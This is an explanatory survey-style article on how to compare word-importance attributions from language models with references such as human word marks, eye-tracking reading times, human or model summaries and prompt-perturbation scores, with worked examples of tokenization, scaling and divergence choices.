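# Comparing word-importance scores from language models with a reference when there is no standard measure or baseline

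## What word-importance scores are and why comparing them is hard

A language model takes in a text and produces an output, such as a verdict on a film review or a summary of a news article. People who debug or audit such models often want to know which words the output depended on. The usual answer is an *attribution*, a set of numbers, one per word or token, meant to show how much each contributed to the output. (A token is the unit in which a model reads text, either a whole word or a piece of one.) The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines this mathematically. A model f turns an input x with d features into a single number f(x), and an attribution is a list of d numbers that divides the credit or blame for f(x) among the features.

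Word-importance scores come from several sources. Attention weights set how much each token draws on every other token inside a Transformer, the architecture of most current language models. Gradients measure how steeply the output changes when a word's internal representation shifts slightly. Removal methods delete or mask a word and measure how much the output changes. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, average a word's effect over many combinations of present and absent words. Scores can also be based on the model's own output, so that a word scores high if it appears in most of the summaries the model writes of a text.

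These sources can give contradictory scores for a single word. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four common methods to one sentence and one sentiment classifier, built on Google's early language model BERT. One method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth gave it a middling score. A developer who suspected that the classifier reacted to the names of people in film could not have told from these scores whether the example supported the suspicion.

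An *importance distribution* is a set of importance scores over the words of one text, scaled so that none is negative and they sum to one. Raw scores of 6, 3, 1 and 0 for a four-word text become 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. *What Matters to an LLM?* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines such a distribution for a given model and document, where a word's share reflects how strongly the model tends to include it when the summary has to be short. The *reference* is the set of importance scores that a researcher compares an attribution with. It may come from people, who mark words or spend more time reading some of them, or from a model's behaviour.

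### Plausibility and faithfulness

An attribution can be judged on *plausibility*, which is how well it agrees with what people consider important, or on *faithfulness*, which is how well it reflects what drove the model's output. Much of the confusion in the field comes from mixing up the two. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that many authors did not separate them, and that most did not say which one they were evaluating.

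When a model relies on a spurious word, a plausible attribution can differ from a faithful one. Bastings and colleagues built such models on purpose. They inserted meaningless tokens, "#0" or "#1", into some of the training texts and let the token alone determine the label. On test texts where only the planted tokens predicted the label, the resulting classifiers were right at least 99.7% of the time, while classifiers trained without the planted data scored 50%, which is chance. So the planted token must have driven the decision. Suppose one attribution for a film review puts its weight on "superb" and "moving", and another puts it on "#1". A human reader would prefer the first, which is plausible but wrong about the model, and would see the second as a malfunction even though it is faithful.

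The same thing happens when nobody has planted a shortcut. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier findings that BERT classifiers trained on film reviews largely ignored the text of a review once it contained a pattern such as "7 / 10". In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) swapped words in a large language model's prompts for near neighbours and compared the resulting distributions of answers. In one request for legal advice, the answers depended on the alleged crime, as one would hope, but in another they depended on the person's name, which had no bearing on the question. These two examples don't show how common the fault is, but an auditor would want a faithful attribution in such a case, however odd it looked.

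Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement, including labels that people made in advance, because if people could tell what drove the model, nobody would need the attribution. They also ruled out testing whether an explanation helps users do a task better. In their imaginary counterexample, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although they cannot tell from the highlights which words the model used.

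They also recommended treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a determined critic will always find inputs on which it fails, and a yes-or-no verdict will nearly always be no. That seems right, but the degree of faithfulness then has to be expressed as a number, which requires a formula and a scale.

### Three comparisons and the questions they answer

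Researchers compare importance scores in three settings, and a similar-looking number means something different in each.

The usual test of plausibility is whether the words that matter to a model also matter to human readers. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure this by how closely a model's highlights resemble those of human annotators. A low score means either that the model relies on different words than people do, or that it relies on the same words and the attribution misreports this. The comparison alone cannot separate these two causes.

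Comparing a model's internals with its behaviour requires no human markings. Zhou and colleagues recorded how much attention each word of a document received before the model began its summary, then compared this with how often the word appeared in summaries that the same model wrote at ten different lengths. This tests whether a measurement inside the model predicts its behaviour, which is closer to testing faithfulness than any comparison with human markings. The result is still a correlation, and Zhou and colleagues leave experiments that manipulate the internals to future work.

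A third group of studies compares one attribution method with another. The dispute over attention began with such a comparison. According to *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026), Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that attention weights often correlate weakly with other importance measures, and later authors replied that the conclusion depends on what one means by an explanation. Weak agreement is common beyond attention too. Sarpong and Commey report a study by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (Rank correlation compares two orderings of the same words, with 1 for identical orderings and 0 for no relation.) Such weak agreement shows that the choice of method matters, but not which method is right. Methods may also agree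 closely because they share a mistaken assumption.

Other studies of this kind compare methods by applying the same test to each. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) does this for attention, gradient and perturbation scores on Llama and Mistral models, with random scores as a control. Which method does best then depends on the test. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), two measures based on the likelihood of the model's output ranked the methods similarly, but a measure built on another principle ranked them substantially differently, with different winners on two Qwen models. The paper attributes this to the likelihood-based measures favouring methods that use the same kind of perturbation as they do.

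Methods may also disagree because they are used to answer different questions. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model translating "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The French words just before "noir" account for how the model predicted it as the next token, while "black" is the part of the request that gave it its meaning. Nguyen measured the effect on 120 short factual questions put to a model called OLMoE. When the model's own earlier output was eligible for credit, it received 29% of the total, slightly more than the 25% that the user's question received. Excluding that output also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens, with a correlation of only 0.63 between the old and new rankings.

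### No standard measure and no baseline

Zhou and colleagues point out in an appendix that importance distributions have no standard measure and no clear theoretical baseline, which makes it harder to choose a measure and to interpret the result. Researchers who evaluate generated text, by contrast, have customary measures such as ROUGE, which counts the word sequences that a text shares with a human-written reference. Years of published ROUGE scores give each new score some context, even for researchers who dislike the measure.

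They scored attention heads, the separate units that compute attention weights, with nDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when a head ranks the reference's most important words among its first ten. One of the best heads in a small Llama model averaged 0.769 on chat dialogues. That score is hard to interpret because whether it is high depends on what a head with no information about importance would have scored on the same dialogues, and that value can't be derived from theory.

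Several properties of word-importance scores make them hard to compare, so agreeing on a formula would not be enough to fix the lack of a standard measure or baseline.

Importance has no unit. An attention weight is a share, a gradient is a rate of change, and a removal score may be a difference in probability, with no fixed way to convert one into another. Some methods satisfy completeness, which means that their scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), the output for the real input x minus the output for a neutral baseline input x′. This fixes the total, but someone still has to choose the neutral input, and researchers use both all-zeros inputs and average inputs. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

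Comparing only the order of the words, without the units, does not solve this. Nguyen used the same method, Integrated Gradients, to explain the same output token three times, changing only whether it explained the token's raw score (its logit), its probability, or the logarithm of that probability. The orderings of the prompt tokens for probability and log-probability correlated at 0.47, although those two quantities always rank a model's candidate outputs identically. The ordering for the raw score correlated at 0.57 with the one for log-probability and at 0.62 with the one for probability. These figures come from one method and essentially one model, so their exact size may not carry over, but an author who reports "the attribution" without naming the quantity omits important information.

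Scores may also carry a sign. Shilpika and colleagues score a prompt token by

A = log [ P(response | full prompt) / P(response | prompt with the token's identity hidden) ],

where hiding the identity means averaging over every token that could have stood in that place. If the response has probability 0.02 with the token and 0.01 without it, A is log 2, about 0.69. With the two probabilities reversed, A is −0.69: the token made the response less likely. A human reader who highlights important words has no way to record a negative. Whether a score of −0.69 marks an important word or an unhelpful one depends on whether the reference captures influence of any kind or only support.

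Comparison is also hard because many words have little or no importance. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, about half of the word scores were 0.1, meaning that one summary in ten contained the word, and only about 6–8% were 0.8 or higher. Across six models, 53.5–65.3% of the words in news articles and 22.3–52.2% of those in chat dialogues never appeared in a summary. A measure that weights all words equally will therefore depend heavily on ties and tiny differences among unimportant words, while one that includes only the top-scoring words will depend on a handful of words.

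Scores from texts of different lengths are hard to pool. The news articles had roughly 300 words to score and the dialogues about 80. If two people each pick ten words at random from the same text, they will share on average 0.33 words in an article and 1.25 in a dialogue (10 × 10 divided by the number of words), nearly four times as many. An attribution could therefore look better on dialogues just because they are shorter.

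The main obstacle is that nobody can observe the true distribution. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this about the distribution they estimate from repeated summaries. Others have used human reasoning, gradients, changes in predicted probability or simpler stand-in models as substitutes, and Bastings and colleagues found that these had led to different recommendations about which method to use. Their own test, which plants tokens in the text, comes closest to a known answer, but it establishes only which one or two words should rank highest in a classifier trained for the experiment. It gives no correct scores for the rest of the text.

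To compare word-importance scores with a reference, the researcher chooses the reference, puts both sets of scores on the same words and the same scale, and picks a measure. Interpreting the result requires two more values. The *chance level* is the score that a stated kind of uninformative attribution would get, and the *ceiling* is the score that one equally good reference gets against another. The researcher then repeats the comparison with other defensible choices to see whether the conclusion holds. Removal tests, which need no reference distribution, can provide a separate check.

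## Choosing the reference

The choice of reference can change the result of the comparison because different references measure different things. The same word-importance scores can agree well with one reference and badly with another, and both results can be correct.

### Words that people mark

A researcher shows people a text and its correct answer, such as the sentiment of a film review, and asks them to mark the words that support that answer. The result is a mask with a 1 for each marked word and a 0 for every other word, so it does not rank the marked words. The people know nothing about the model, so if it gets the answer wrong, their marks support an answer that the model did not give.

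Researchers often buy this work on crowdsourcing sites, where anyone with an account can do small tasks for a few cents each. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested how much the details of the procedure matter. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to mark words in 100 snippets from film reviews and 100 common-sense questions, with three workers per text. They warned workers that a submission with no marked words would earn nothing. Even so, about 17% of the common-sense submissions from workers with a past approval rate above 80% were empty. Only about 1.7% of workers with an approval rate above 95% sent in an empty one.

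Some of the submissions that did contain marks were no better, because workers marked only the first word of a text, scattered their marks over punctuation and words like "the" and "is", or missed words that obviously mattered. Requiring a high approval rate or the site's "master" qualification did not keep such workers out, so Chiang and Lee ran a trial round and picked reliable workers by hand for the rest of their experiments. Anyone who reuses existing marks would want to know whether the people who collected them took similar care, but Chiang and Lee found that none of the seven datasets in ERASER, a widely used collection, documented both the workers' qualifications and the detailed instructions.

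The instructions mattered even with good workers. Workers told to mark each word that "supports" the reviewer's sentiment marked 36% of the words in a text on average. Those told to mark a word only if removing it would make them less confident about the sentiment marked 21%, and they agreed with each other more. When the instructions included examples of long marked phrases, the share rose to 45%.

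Chiang and Lee then used the different sets of marks to evaluate attribution methods on a single BERT classifier. The scores below are Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Attribution method | Mark words that support the sentiment | Mark words whose removal lowers confidence | Follow examples with long phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
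| Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Occlusion | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

Integrated Gradients scores higher than the plain gradient under the removal instruction and clearly lower when workers follow the long examples. The classifier and its importance scores are the same in both cases; only the workers' instructions differ. These are averages over 100 short texts, and the results for the common-sense questions looked different, possibly because the classifier was poor at that task. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but a lead of a few hundredths over another method clearly means little unless readers know the instructions.

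The row for occlusion shows a score of only 0.34, below both gradient methods, even though occlusion removes words and so comes very close to what workers were told to imagine under the removal instruction. The workers were predicting the effect on their own confidence, and the classifier's confidence may have depended on other words.

Even careful annotators disagree, so the researcher has to choose how to merge their marks. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of doing this for hate speech detection. In one example, a post about immigration, all three annotators marked "immigration", "islamic", "progressives" and "globalists", two marked "illegal" and "liberal", and one marked "culture", "refugees" and "idiot". A majority mask keeps the six words that at least two annotators marked, and a union mask keeps all nine. Graded marks also keep all nine,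 but score each word 1, 0.67 or 0.33 according to how many annotators marked it.

An attribution that selects all nine words makes three errors against the majority mask and none against the union. The majority isn't obviously right here. The annotator who marked "idiot" labelled the post offensive, while the other two labelled it hate speech, so the extra words probably reflect a different reading of the post rather than a lapse of attention.

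Muscato and colleagues trained BERT-based classifiers to direct their attention towards the marked words, using different versions of the marks. They concluded that softer versions generally did better, but their results are more mixed. With one training method on English posts, graded marks and labels gave 0.798 on a measure of how well attention ranks marked words above unmarked ones, against 0.753 for majority marks. On Portuguese comments, where annotators agreed more, majority marks scored higher, at 0.831 against 0.814. Because the marks also served as training targets, each score comes from a different classifier, so the scores can't isolate the effect of changing only the reference. Graded marks are still worth keeping because researchers can convert them into a majority or union mask later, but can't recover them from a majority mask.

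A good match with marked words is evidence of plausibility, which is useful to know if a product will show the attribution as highlighting.

### Reading times

Using reading times as the reference avoids asking people to decide what "important" means, which they have to do when they mark words. An eye-tracker records where a reader's eyes pause and for how long. A word's total reading time is the sum of all pauses on it, including any after the reader goes back to it. Averaging each word's total over readers and dividing by the sum for the sentence gives an importance distribution.

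Early comparisons used English text and models of the BERT generation. In *Relative Importance in Sentence Processing*, Hollenstein and Beinborn (2021) compared reading times with attention weights and gradient-based saliency. To compute saliency, they hid a word and measured how sensitive the model's prediction of it was to each word in the sentence. In *A Cross-lingual Comparison of Human and Model Relative Word Importance*, Morger, Brandl and colleagues (2022) summarise the outcome as a weak correlation between attention and reading times, with saliency more promising.

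Morger and colleagues extended the comparison to English, Dutch, German and Russian. Their five eye-tracking corpora ranged from 14 people reading a whole novel in English to 103 people reading single Russian sentences. For each sentence, they computed the rank correlation between reading times and a BERT model's importance scores, then averaged over sentences. The best correlations were about 0.8 for German and about 0.5 for Russian, Dutch and the English novel. Saliency did well throughout. Attention from the last layer did worse, but first-layer attention did about as well as saliency in most cases, so the earlier weak result for attention did not hold for every layer. The type of text seemed to matter more than the language, since results for the English novel were closer to those for its Dutch translation than to those for English reviews and Wikipedia articles.

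A correlation of 0.8 between BERT's importance scores and German reading times may reflect word length and frequency rather than agreement about which words are important. People spend longer on long words and on rare words, whatever those words contribute to the meaning. In the German corpus, the number of letters in a word correlated with reading time at 0.85, higher than any of BERT's importance scores did. The model scores also rose with word length and fell with word frequency, so they would correlate with reading time even if the two had nothing else in common.

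Morger and colleagues found in a regression that word length and frequency improved the prediction of reading times beyond what the model's scores achieved alone, so the scores had not fully captured even these simple effects. A study that uses reading times as the reference should at least report how well word length and word frequency predict them on the same sentences. Reading times are also likely to miss some words that matter a great deal. "Not" is short and common, so a reader may barely pause on it in "not worth seeing", even though it reverses the meaning.

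The reader's purpose also affects the reference. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) tracked the eyes of people choosing between two responses to a prompt, the kind of judgement developers use to train chatbots. The study took 360 prompts and 720 responses from a public collection of assistant conversations and divided the prompts into eight sets of 45, with three people assigned to each set. Each of the 24 participants judged 30 prompts and could skip any they lacked the background knowledge to judge. For every word, the dataset contains the length of the first pause, the number of pauses and the total reading time, among other measures.

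Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that people read preferred and rejected responses differently, and that their reading measures correlated more strongly with the attention of Transformer models on the preferred responses. The change in correlation could come from the readers or the models, so it doesn't show that the models attend to good text in a more human way. At most three people read each response, so one person's habits can also shift the average much more than in a corpus with 75 or 103 readers.

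Reading times are a suitable reference for testing whether a model's scores follow human processing effort. The readers did not have to say which words were important, and a word can take effort to read for reasons unrelated to its importance, such as an unfamiliar spelling.

### Words in human summaries

Summarisation datasets usually include human-written summaries, which can serve as a reference with little extra work. A word in the source text counts as important if it also appears in the summary. Zhou and colleagues used this as one of their points of comparison and called it a proxy because nobody had marked the words of the source text directly.

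An invented example shows the weakness of this reference. An article contains the sentence "The court acquitted the senator", and the human summary has "Judges cleared the politician". The summary keeps the sentence's meaning, but the only word they share is "the". Exact matching therefore gives "the" a score of 1 and gives "court", "acquitted" and "senator" a score of 0. Matching words by meaning would reduce the problem, but the result would then also depend on the tool used to identify words with the same meaning.

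A single summary also gives the same score of zero to a detail that its writer nearly included and one that the writer never considered. One remedy, used in an older evaluation method called Pyramid, is to collect several summaries of the same text and count how many contain each piece of information. If four of five writers mention the acquittal, it scores 0.8, and a detail that only one writer mentions scores 0.2. But few datasets have that many summaries per text, and writers with different instructions or length limits will keep different details.

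A match with human summaries can show that an attribution favours words the editor kept. When the match is poor, the first thing to check is whether the editor paraphrased the source.

### The model's own summaries

If the question is about the model, its own summaries make a more direct reference. The idea behind summary persistence is that a writer with little space has to drop the less important material first. The ten summaries that Zhou and colleagues requested for each text had target lengths from 10 to 100 words, in steps of ten, so k = 10. The score of a word u is the share of those summaries that contain it:

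I(u) = (1/k) Σ 1[u in summary i],

where the sum runs over the k summaries and 1[…] is 1 if the word appears in summary i and 0 if it does not.

In an invented example, the word "flood" appears in all ten summaries of an article about a flood, so it scores 10/10 = 1. "Bridge" appears only in the 50-word summary and the five longer ones, so it scores 6/10 = 0.6. "Tuesday" appears only in the 100-word summary, so it scores 1/10 = 0.1. A word that never appears scores 0.

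The formula treats all summary lengths alike. If "bridge" had appeared in only the six shortest summaries, it would also have scored 0.6, although a high-priority word would be expected to stay as summaries get longer. Interpreting the score as a priority therefore assumes that longer summaries add to shorter ones and that the model keeps to the requested length. Zhou and colleagues say the model did not always keep to it.

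The score also mixes importance with grammatical necessity. In one set of news examples, the words that scored 0.9 or more included "international", "court" and "palestinian", but also "in". In French call-centre dialogues, "le", "un", "pour" and "de" were near the top. Even a short summary can hardly avoid such words. An attribution that gave "de" almost no weight would match this reference less well, though most people would consider that weight sensible. Paraphrase is also a problem, since a model may write "rising water" instead of "flood".

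One way around the problem of wording is to track information instead of words. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025) had 13 models summarise clinical trial abstracts, sections of research papers and meeting transcripts at five lengths from 10 to 200 words. They recorded how fully each summary answered a list of questions, such as "What was the main intervention used in the study?" If even a model's shortest summaries answer a question, the model treats that information as important.

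They also asked 18 specialists, including physicians for the clinical trials, to rate the importance of each question from 1 to 5. The rank correlation between the models' behaviour and these ratings averaged 0.24 for 200-word summaries, which matched the specialists better on average than the other lengths did. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.35. A baseline that selected content at random up to the same length reached 0.22, so by this test the average model was hardly closer to the specialists than random selection was.

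The correlation with the models was weak partly because the specialists often disagreed among themselves, particularly about the research papers. But it was also weak for meetings and clinical trials, where the specialists agreed much more. Trienes and colleagues add that the ratings aren't a gold standard, because people may rate a question as important but still leave its answer out of a summary. The study covers models from 2023 and 2024 and scores questions, so it can't provide a figure for word scores in current models.

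Trienes and colleagues also asked GPT-4o directly which information it considers important. Its ratings of the questions correlated with the specialists' ratings at 0.53, while the priorities implied by its summaries correlated with them at only 0.25. The model's ratings and summaries correlated with each other at 0.50. A researcher who used the model's ratings as a reference for its behaviour would therefore get a partly wrong picture and overestimate how closely that behaviour matches the specialists' priorities.

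### Words in a prompt

Summaries show which words a model keeps, but many words matter without appearing in the output. The words in the prompt "Let's think step-by-step" matter only through their effect on the answer, which a researcher can test by changing the words.

Gohari Sadr, Madhusudan and Emami (2025), in *Think or Step-by-Step?*, turned this into a measure called the ZIP score. For each word in a prompt they produced several altered prompts, replacing the word with a synonym or a related term, or removing it. A filter discarded versions that were ungrammatical or had drifted too far from the original, which left about nine per word. For tasks with a definite answer, the score of a word w is

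ZIP(w) = 100 × (1/N) Σₜ (1/k) Σⱼ d(t, j),

where N is the number of test questions, k is the number of altered prompts, and d(t, j) is 1 if altered prompt j changes the model's answer to question t and 0 if it does not.

In their worked example, the prompt is "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" and the question is whether 29 is prime. The model still answers "prime" when "pause" replaces "breath", so d is 0. It answers "composite" when "look" replaces "breath", so d is 1. The score of "breath" on this one question is 100 × (0 + 1)/2 = 50.

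A model that samples its answers sometimes gives different answers to the same prompt. Gohari Sadr and colleagues therefore also ran the original prompt repeatedly, and called a word significantly important only if altering it changed the answers more than repetition did. As a further check, they wrote 20 prompts with an obvious key word, such as "Say the word green". On GPT-4o mini, the ZIP score identified the key word in 90% of these prompts, compared with 60% for LIME, an older method that deletes words at random and fits a simple model to the results.

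The score measures influence, which can be harmful. In one case, removing "step-by-step" from a prompt made GPT-4o mini more accurate. The score also depends on how difficult the task is. "Step-by-step" scored 28.44 on a set of algebra problems that the model solved 68% of the time and 5.83 on easier problems that it solved 92% of the time. A model changes its answer more readily when it is uncertain, so these numbers alone don't show that the phrase matters five times as much for algebra.

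To compare their results with human judgement, Gohari Sadr and colleagues asked 15 people to choose up to three words in each prompt that mattered most for solving the task. They then compared the share of people who chose a word with the share of tasks on which the word was significantly important to the model. For "Let's think step-by-step", they judged that GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5-turbo aligned strongly with the human choices and Llama 2 much less.

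That is weak evidence for a general difference between models. The researchers split prompts at spaces, so this prompt has only three words, and participants could choose all of them. Three words have only six possible orders, so a random order has a one in six chance of matching the human order exactly. Longer prompts give a stricter test. The human choices also measure something slightly different from marks on a film review, because people had to guess which parts of an instruction help to solve a task.

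### Matching the reference to the question

A workable rule is to take the reference from the people or model the conclusion is about. If a company wants to know whether its customers will find highlighted words convincing, it needs marks from people like those customers, made under instructions that describe the actual use. If a psychologist wants to know whether a model's scores follow human reading, the reference should be reading times, and the scores should be compared with word length and frequency as predictors of those times. Human summaries are a suitable reference for testing whether a model selects what an editor would. For a claim about what drives a model's output, the reference has to come from that model's behaviour on the same task, because the words that affect GPT-4o mini's output may not affect Llama 2's.

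Breaking this rule brings back the confusion between plausibility and faithfulness, and a small example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a model's output depends on three words in the proportions 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but readers would score the same words 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. An attribution that matches the model's proportions exactly has a rank correlation of −1 with the readers' scores, the lowest possible value. An attribution that copies the readers' scores has a correlation of 1, although it reverses the model's order of importance.

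Real cases are less extreme, but the summaries that Trienes and colleagues studied came close in places. One question about astrophysics papers was which broader context or field the study contributed to. Experts rated its importance at 2.4 out of 5 on average, and some said that a specialist would already know the context. The score from the model's summaries, converted to the same scale, was 4.6. For clinical trials, all three physicians rated the statistical results 5, but the score from the summaries was 2.5. An attribution that gave heavy weight to the background of an astrophysics paper and little to the statistics of a trial would match the experts' ratings poorly, but it would fairly describe what the model kept.

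When an attribution and a human reference disagree, the useful next step is to change the words they disagree about in the input and see whether the model's output changes. If the output changes with the words that score highly only in the attribution, but not with those that score highly only in the human reference, the attribution has probably identified words the model relies on, and the disagreement reflects a difference between the model and human readers.

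## Preparing the two sets of scores for comparison

An attribution and its reference rarely come in the same form. The attribution may have a score for every token, some of them negative, while the reference has a 0 or a 1 for every word. The researcher has to put them in the same form before applying any measure, and each step involves a choice that can change the result.

### From tokens to words

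Suppose a model splits one word into three tokens that score 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, and keeps another word as a single token that scores 0.35. Adding the token scores gives the first word 0.6, so it ranks higher than the second. Averaging them gives it 0.2 and taking the largest gives it 0.3, so it ranks lower under either of these rules.

Published studies use all three rules. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds up the scores of a word's pieces because they are Shapley values, and summing keeps the total credit the same. Zhou and colleagues average attention over a word's pieces. Chiang and Lee take the maximum, as does *Learning to Explain* (2026). *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations for models that read documents as both text and images, sums the pieces' scores and then divides by a scaling factor. Any two of these rules could rank words differently given the same token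 scores.

Summing the token scores is the natural choice for methods that satisfy completeness, but it favours words split into many tokens, which tend to be rare words and names. In an example from *DePass* (2025), the name "Danielle Darrieux" takes up five tokens.

Random scores show how each rule affects words split into several tokens. If every token gets a random score between 0 and 1, a one-piece word averages 0.5. A three-piece word averages 1.5 under the sum and 0.75 under the maximum, so both rules inflate its score. The mean keeps the average at 0.5 but makes extreme scores rarer for words with more pieces. A one-piece word scores above 0.9 one time in ten, while a three-piece word does so only about one time in 220. Because none of the three rules is neutral, a study should at least name the one it uses.

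Methods that remove words can avoid the problem by removing the whole word at once. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) found that this gave much more reliable word scores than combining scores for small slices of a recording. Speech has no subword tokens, so the gain in text may be smaller. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) directly tests whether working with words loses information in text, by scoring whole words in its main analysis and tokens in a secondary one. Attention weights and gradients come token by token, so they always need a rule for combining the scores of a word's tokens.

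Splitting words into tokens also affects the scores when the predicted word is split. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) computes which earlier words led a model to predict the next word of a story. When that next word has several tokens, the attribution covers only the first. The earlier words that led the model to predict that token may not be the ones that led it to predict the whole word.

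### Repeated and missing words

Summary persistence gives one score to each distinct word, but attention and gradients score every occurrence separately, so the researcher has to combine the scores for each word's occurrences. If "court" occurs five times with a score of 0.04 each time and "senator" occurs once with 0.1, summing ranks "court" higher (0.2 to 0.1), while averaging ranks it lower (0.04 to 0.1). The sum captures a word's total share, but it also raises the scores of words like "the" that occur throughout the text.

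When the reference has a score for each occurrence of a word, as human marks and reading times do, it is better to keep these scores separate. Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, asked readers to mark the words that showed whether a French press excerpt was news or opinion. In one opinion piece, nearly all of them marked "Et oui" ("and yes") at the start of each of the last three sentences. A single score for "et" would combine these three occurrences with every ordinary "et" in the text.

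Some words have a score in only one of the two sets. To compare models with each other, Zhou and colleagues pooled the words from all the models' summaries of a document and gave each model a score of zero for any word it had not used. Every model then has scores for the same words, but many of those scores are tied at zero. If 60% of the words in a 300-word article score zero, about 36% of all word pairs are tied at zero.

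Shared zeros can also make two models look alike. Suppose one model gives four words the scores 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them the reverse, so that their rank correlation is −1. If we add a third model whose summaries contain four other words, the first two models both get zeros for those words, and their rank correlation rises to 0.73, although neither model has changed. The increase reflects their agreement on which words to leave out, which is useful to know, but it hides their complete disagreement on how to rank the words they keep.

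Zeros cause a more serious problem for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This measure multiplies each word's share in the reference by the logarithm of the ratio of its reference share to its attribution share, then adds up the results for all words. If any word has a share of zero in the attribution but not in the reference, the divergence is infinite, however well the other words match.

The usual remedy is *smoothing*, which adds a small constant to every score and rescales the total to one. The result then depends on the constant. For example, suppose the reference is 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and an attribution of 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0 is nearly right but misses the third word. Its divergence, where lower is better, is 0.37 with a constant of 0.001 and 1.06 with a constant of one millionth. An attribution that gives every word 0.25, and so contains no information, has a divergence of 0.49 in both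 cases. The informative attribution therefore ranks above the uninformative one only with the larger constant.

A larger constant is also risky because it blurs real differences. Adding 0.001 to each of 300 words, for example, spreads 23% of the distribution evenly over the text. Zhou and colleagues report Kullback-Leibler values without stating a smoothing rule, so the values are hard to interpret. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, so it stays finite without smoothing.

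### Negative scores

Suppose a classifier calls the review "dull start but superb film" positive, and an attribution gives "superb" 0.5, "dull" −0.4, "but" −0.1 and the other two words 0. Human marks and summary persistence have no negative values, so the researcher has three options.

Taking absolute values makes "dull" the second most important word, but no longer shows that it counted against the verdict. Setting negative scores to zero gives "dull" the same score as "film", which had no effect. Keeping the signs preserves all the information, but ranks "dull" below "film", and negative scores cannot form an importance distribution.

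Setting negative scores to zero gives the closest match to a reference that records only support for the verdict, while taking absolute values gives a closer match to one that records any change in the output, as the ZIP score does.

Some methods produce scores without a sign, so the researcher cannot choose whether to keep it. The gradient for one token is a list of numbers, one for each dimension of the token's internal representation. Chiang and Lee treated this list as a vector and used its length, which is never negative, as the score. Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) did the same in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, a study of which words in earlier sentences influence a translation. With such a method, a word that counted against the output can still get a high score.

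The result can also depend on whether scores are added before or after taking absolute values. If two pieces of a word score 0.3 and −0.3, adding them first gives 0, while taking absolute values first gives 0.6. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) deals with the same problem for components inside a model, where signed attributions may cancel when added over many texts. It also uses unsigned attributions so that strong effects in opposite directions remain visible.

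### Putting both on one scale

Three ways of scaling are common. Dividing each score by the sum of the scores gives an importance distribution. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and then divides each result by the sum of the results. Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest score and divides by the range, so that the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest 1. Min-max scores do not sum to 1, so they have to be divided by their sum before a divergence is calculated.

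The table shows the result of applying each method to raw attribution scores of 6, 3, 2 and 1, and compares it with reference scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Pearson correlation, unlike rank correlation, uses the values themselves.

| Scaling | Scaled attribution | Rank correlation | Pearson correlation | Kullback-Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division by the sum | 0.50, 0.25, 0.17, 0.08 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
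| Softmax | 0.93, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Min-max, then division by the sum | 0.625, 0.25, 0.125, 0 | 1 | 0.96 | infinite |

None of these methods changes the order of the words, so rank correlation stays the same. Pearson correlation changes only under softmax, which stretches some gaps more than others. The divergence changes with every method, and min-max scaling makes it infinite by turning the lowest score into a zero. nDCG@k uses the order of the attribution scores and the values of the reference scores, so only scaling the reference can change it.

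Softmax is especially hard to justify for scores without a fixed unit, because changing the unit changes the result. Softmax on the original scores gives the first word 0.93. Dividing the same scores by 12 first gives the four words 0.32, 0.25, 0.23 and 0.21, which is almost flat. Attention weights have already been through a softmax inside the model, so a second one would flatten them in the same way.

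Even with careful scaling, two measures of agreement can give opposite impressions. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared attributions for image classifiers with maps of where people looked, after turning both into non-negative distributions that sum to one. For one type of model, Vision Mamba, the two distributions overlapped almost completely, but their linear correlation was close to zero.

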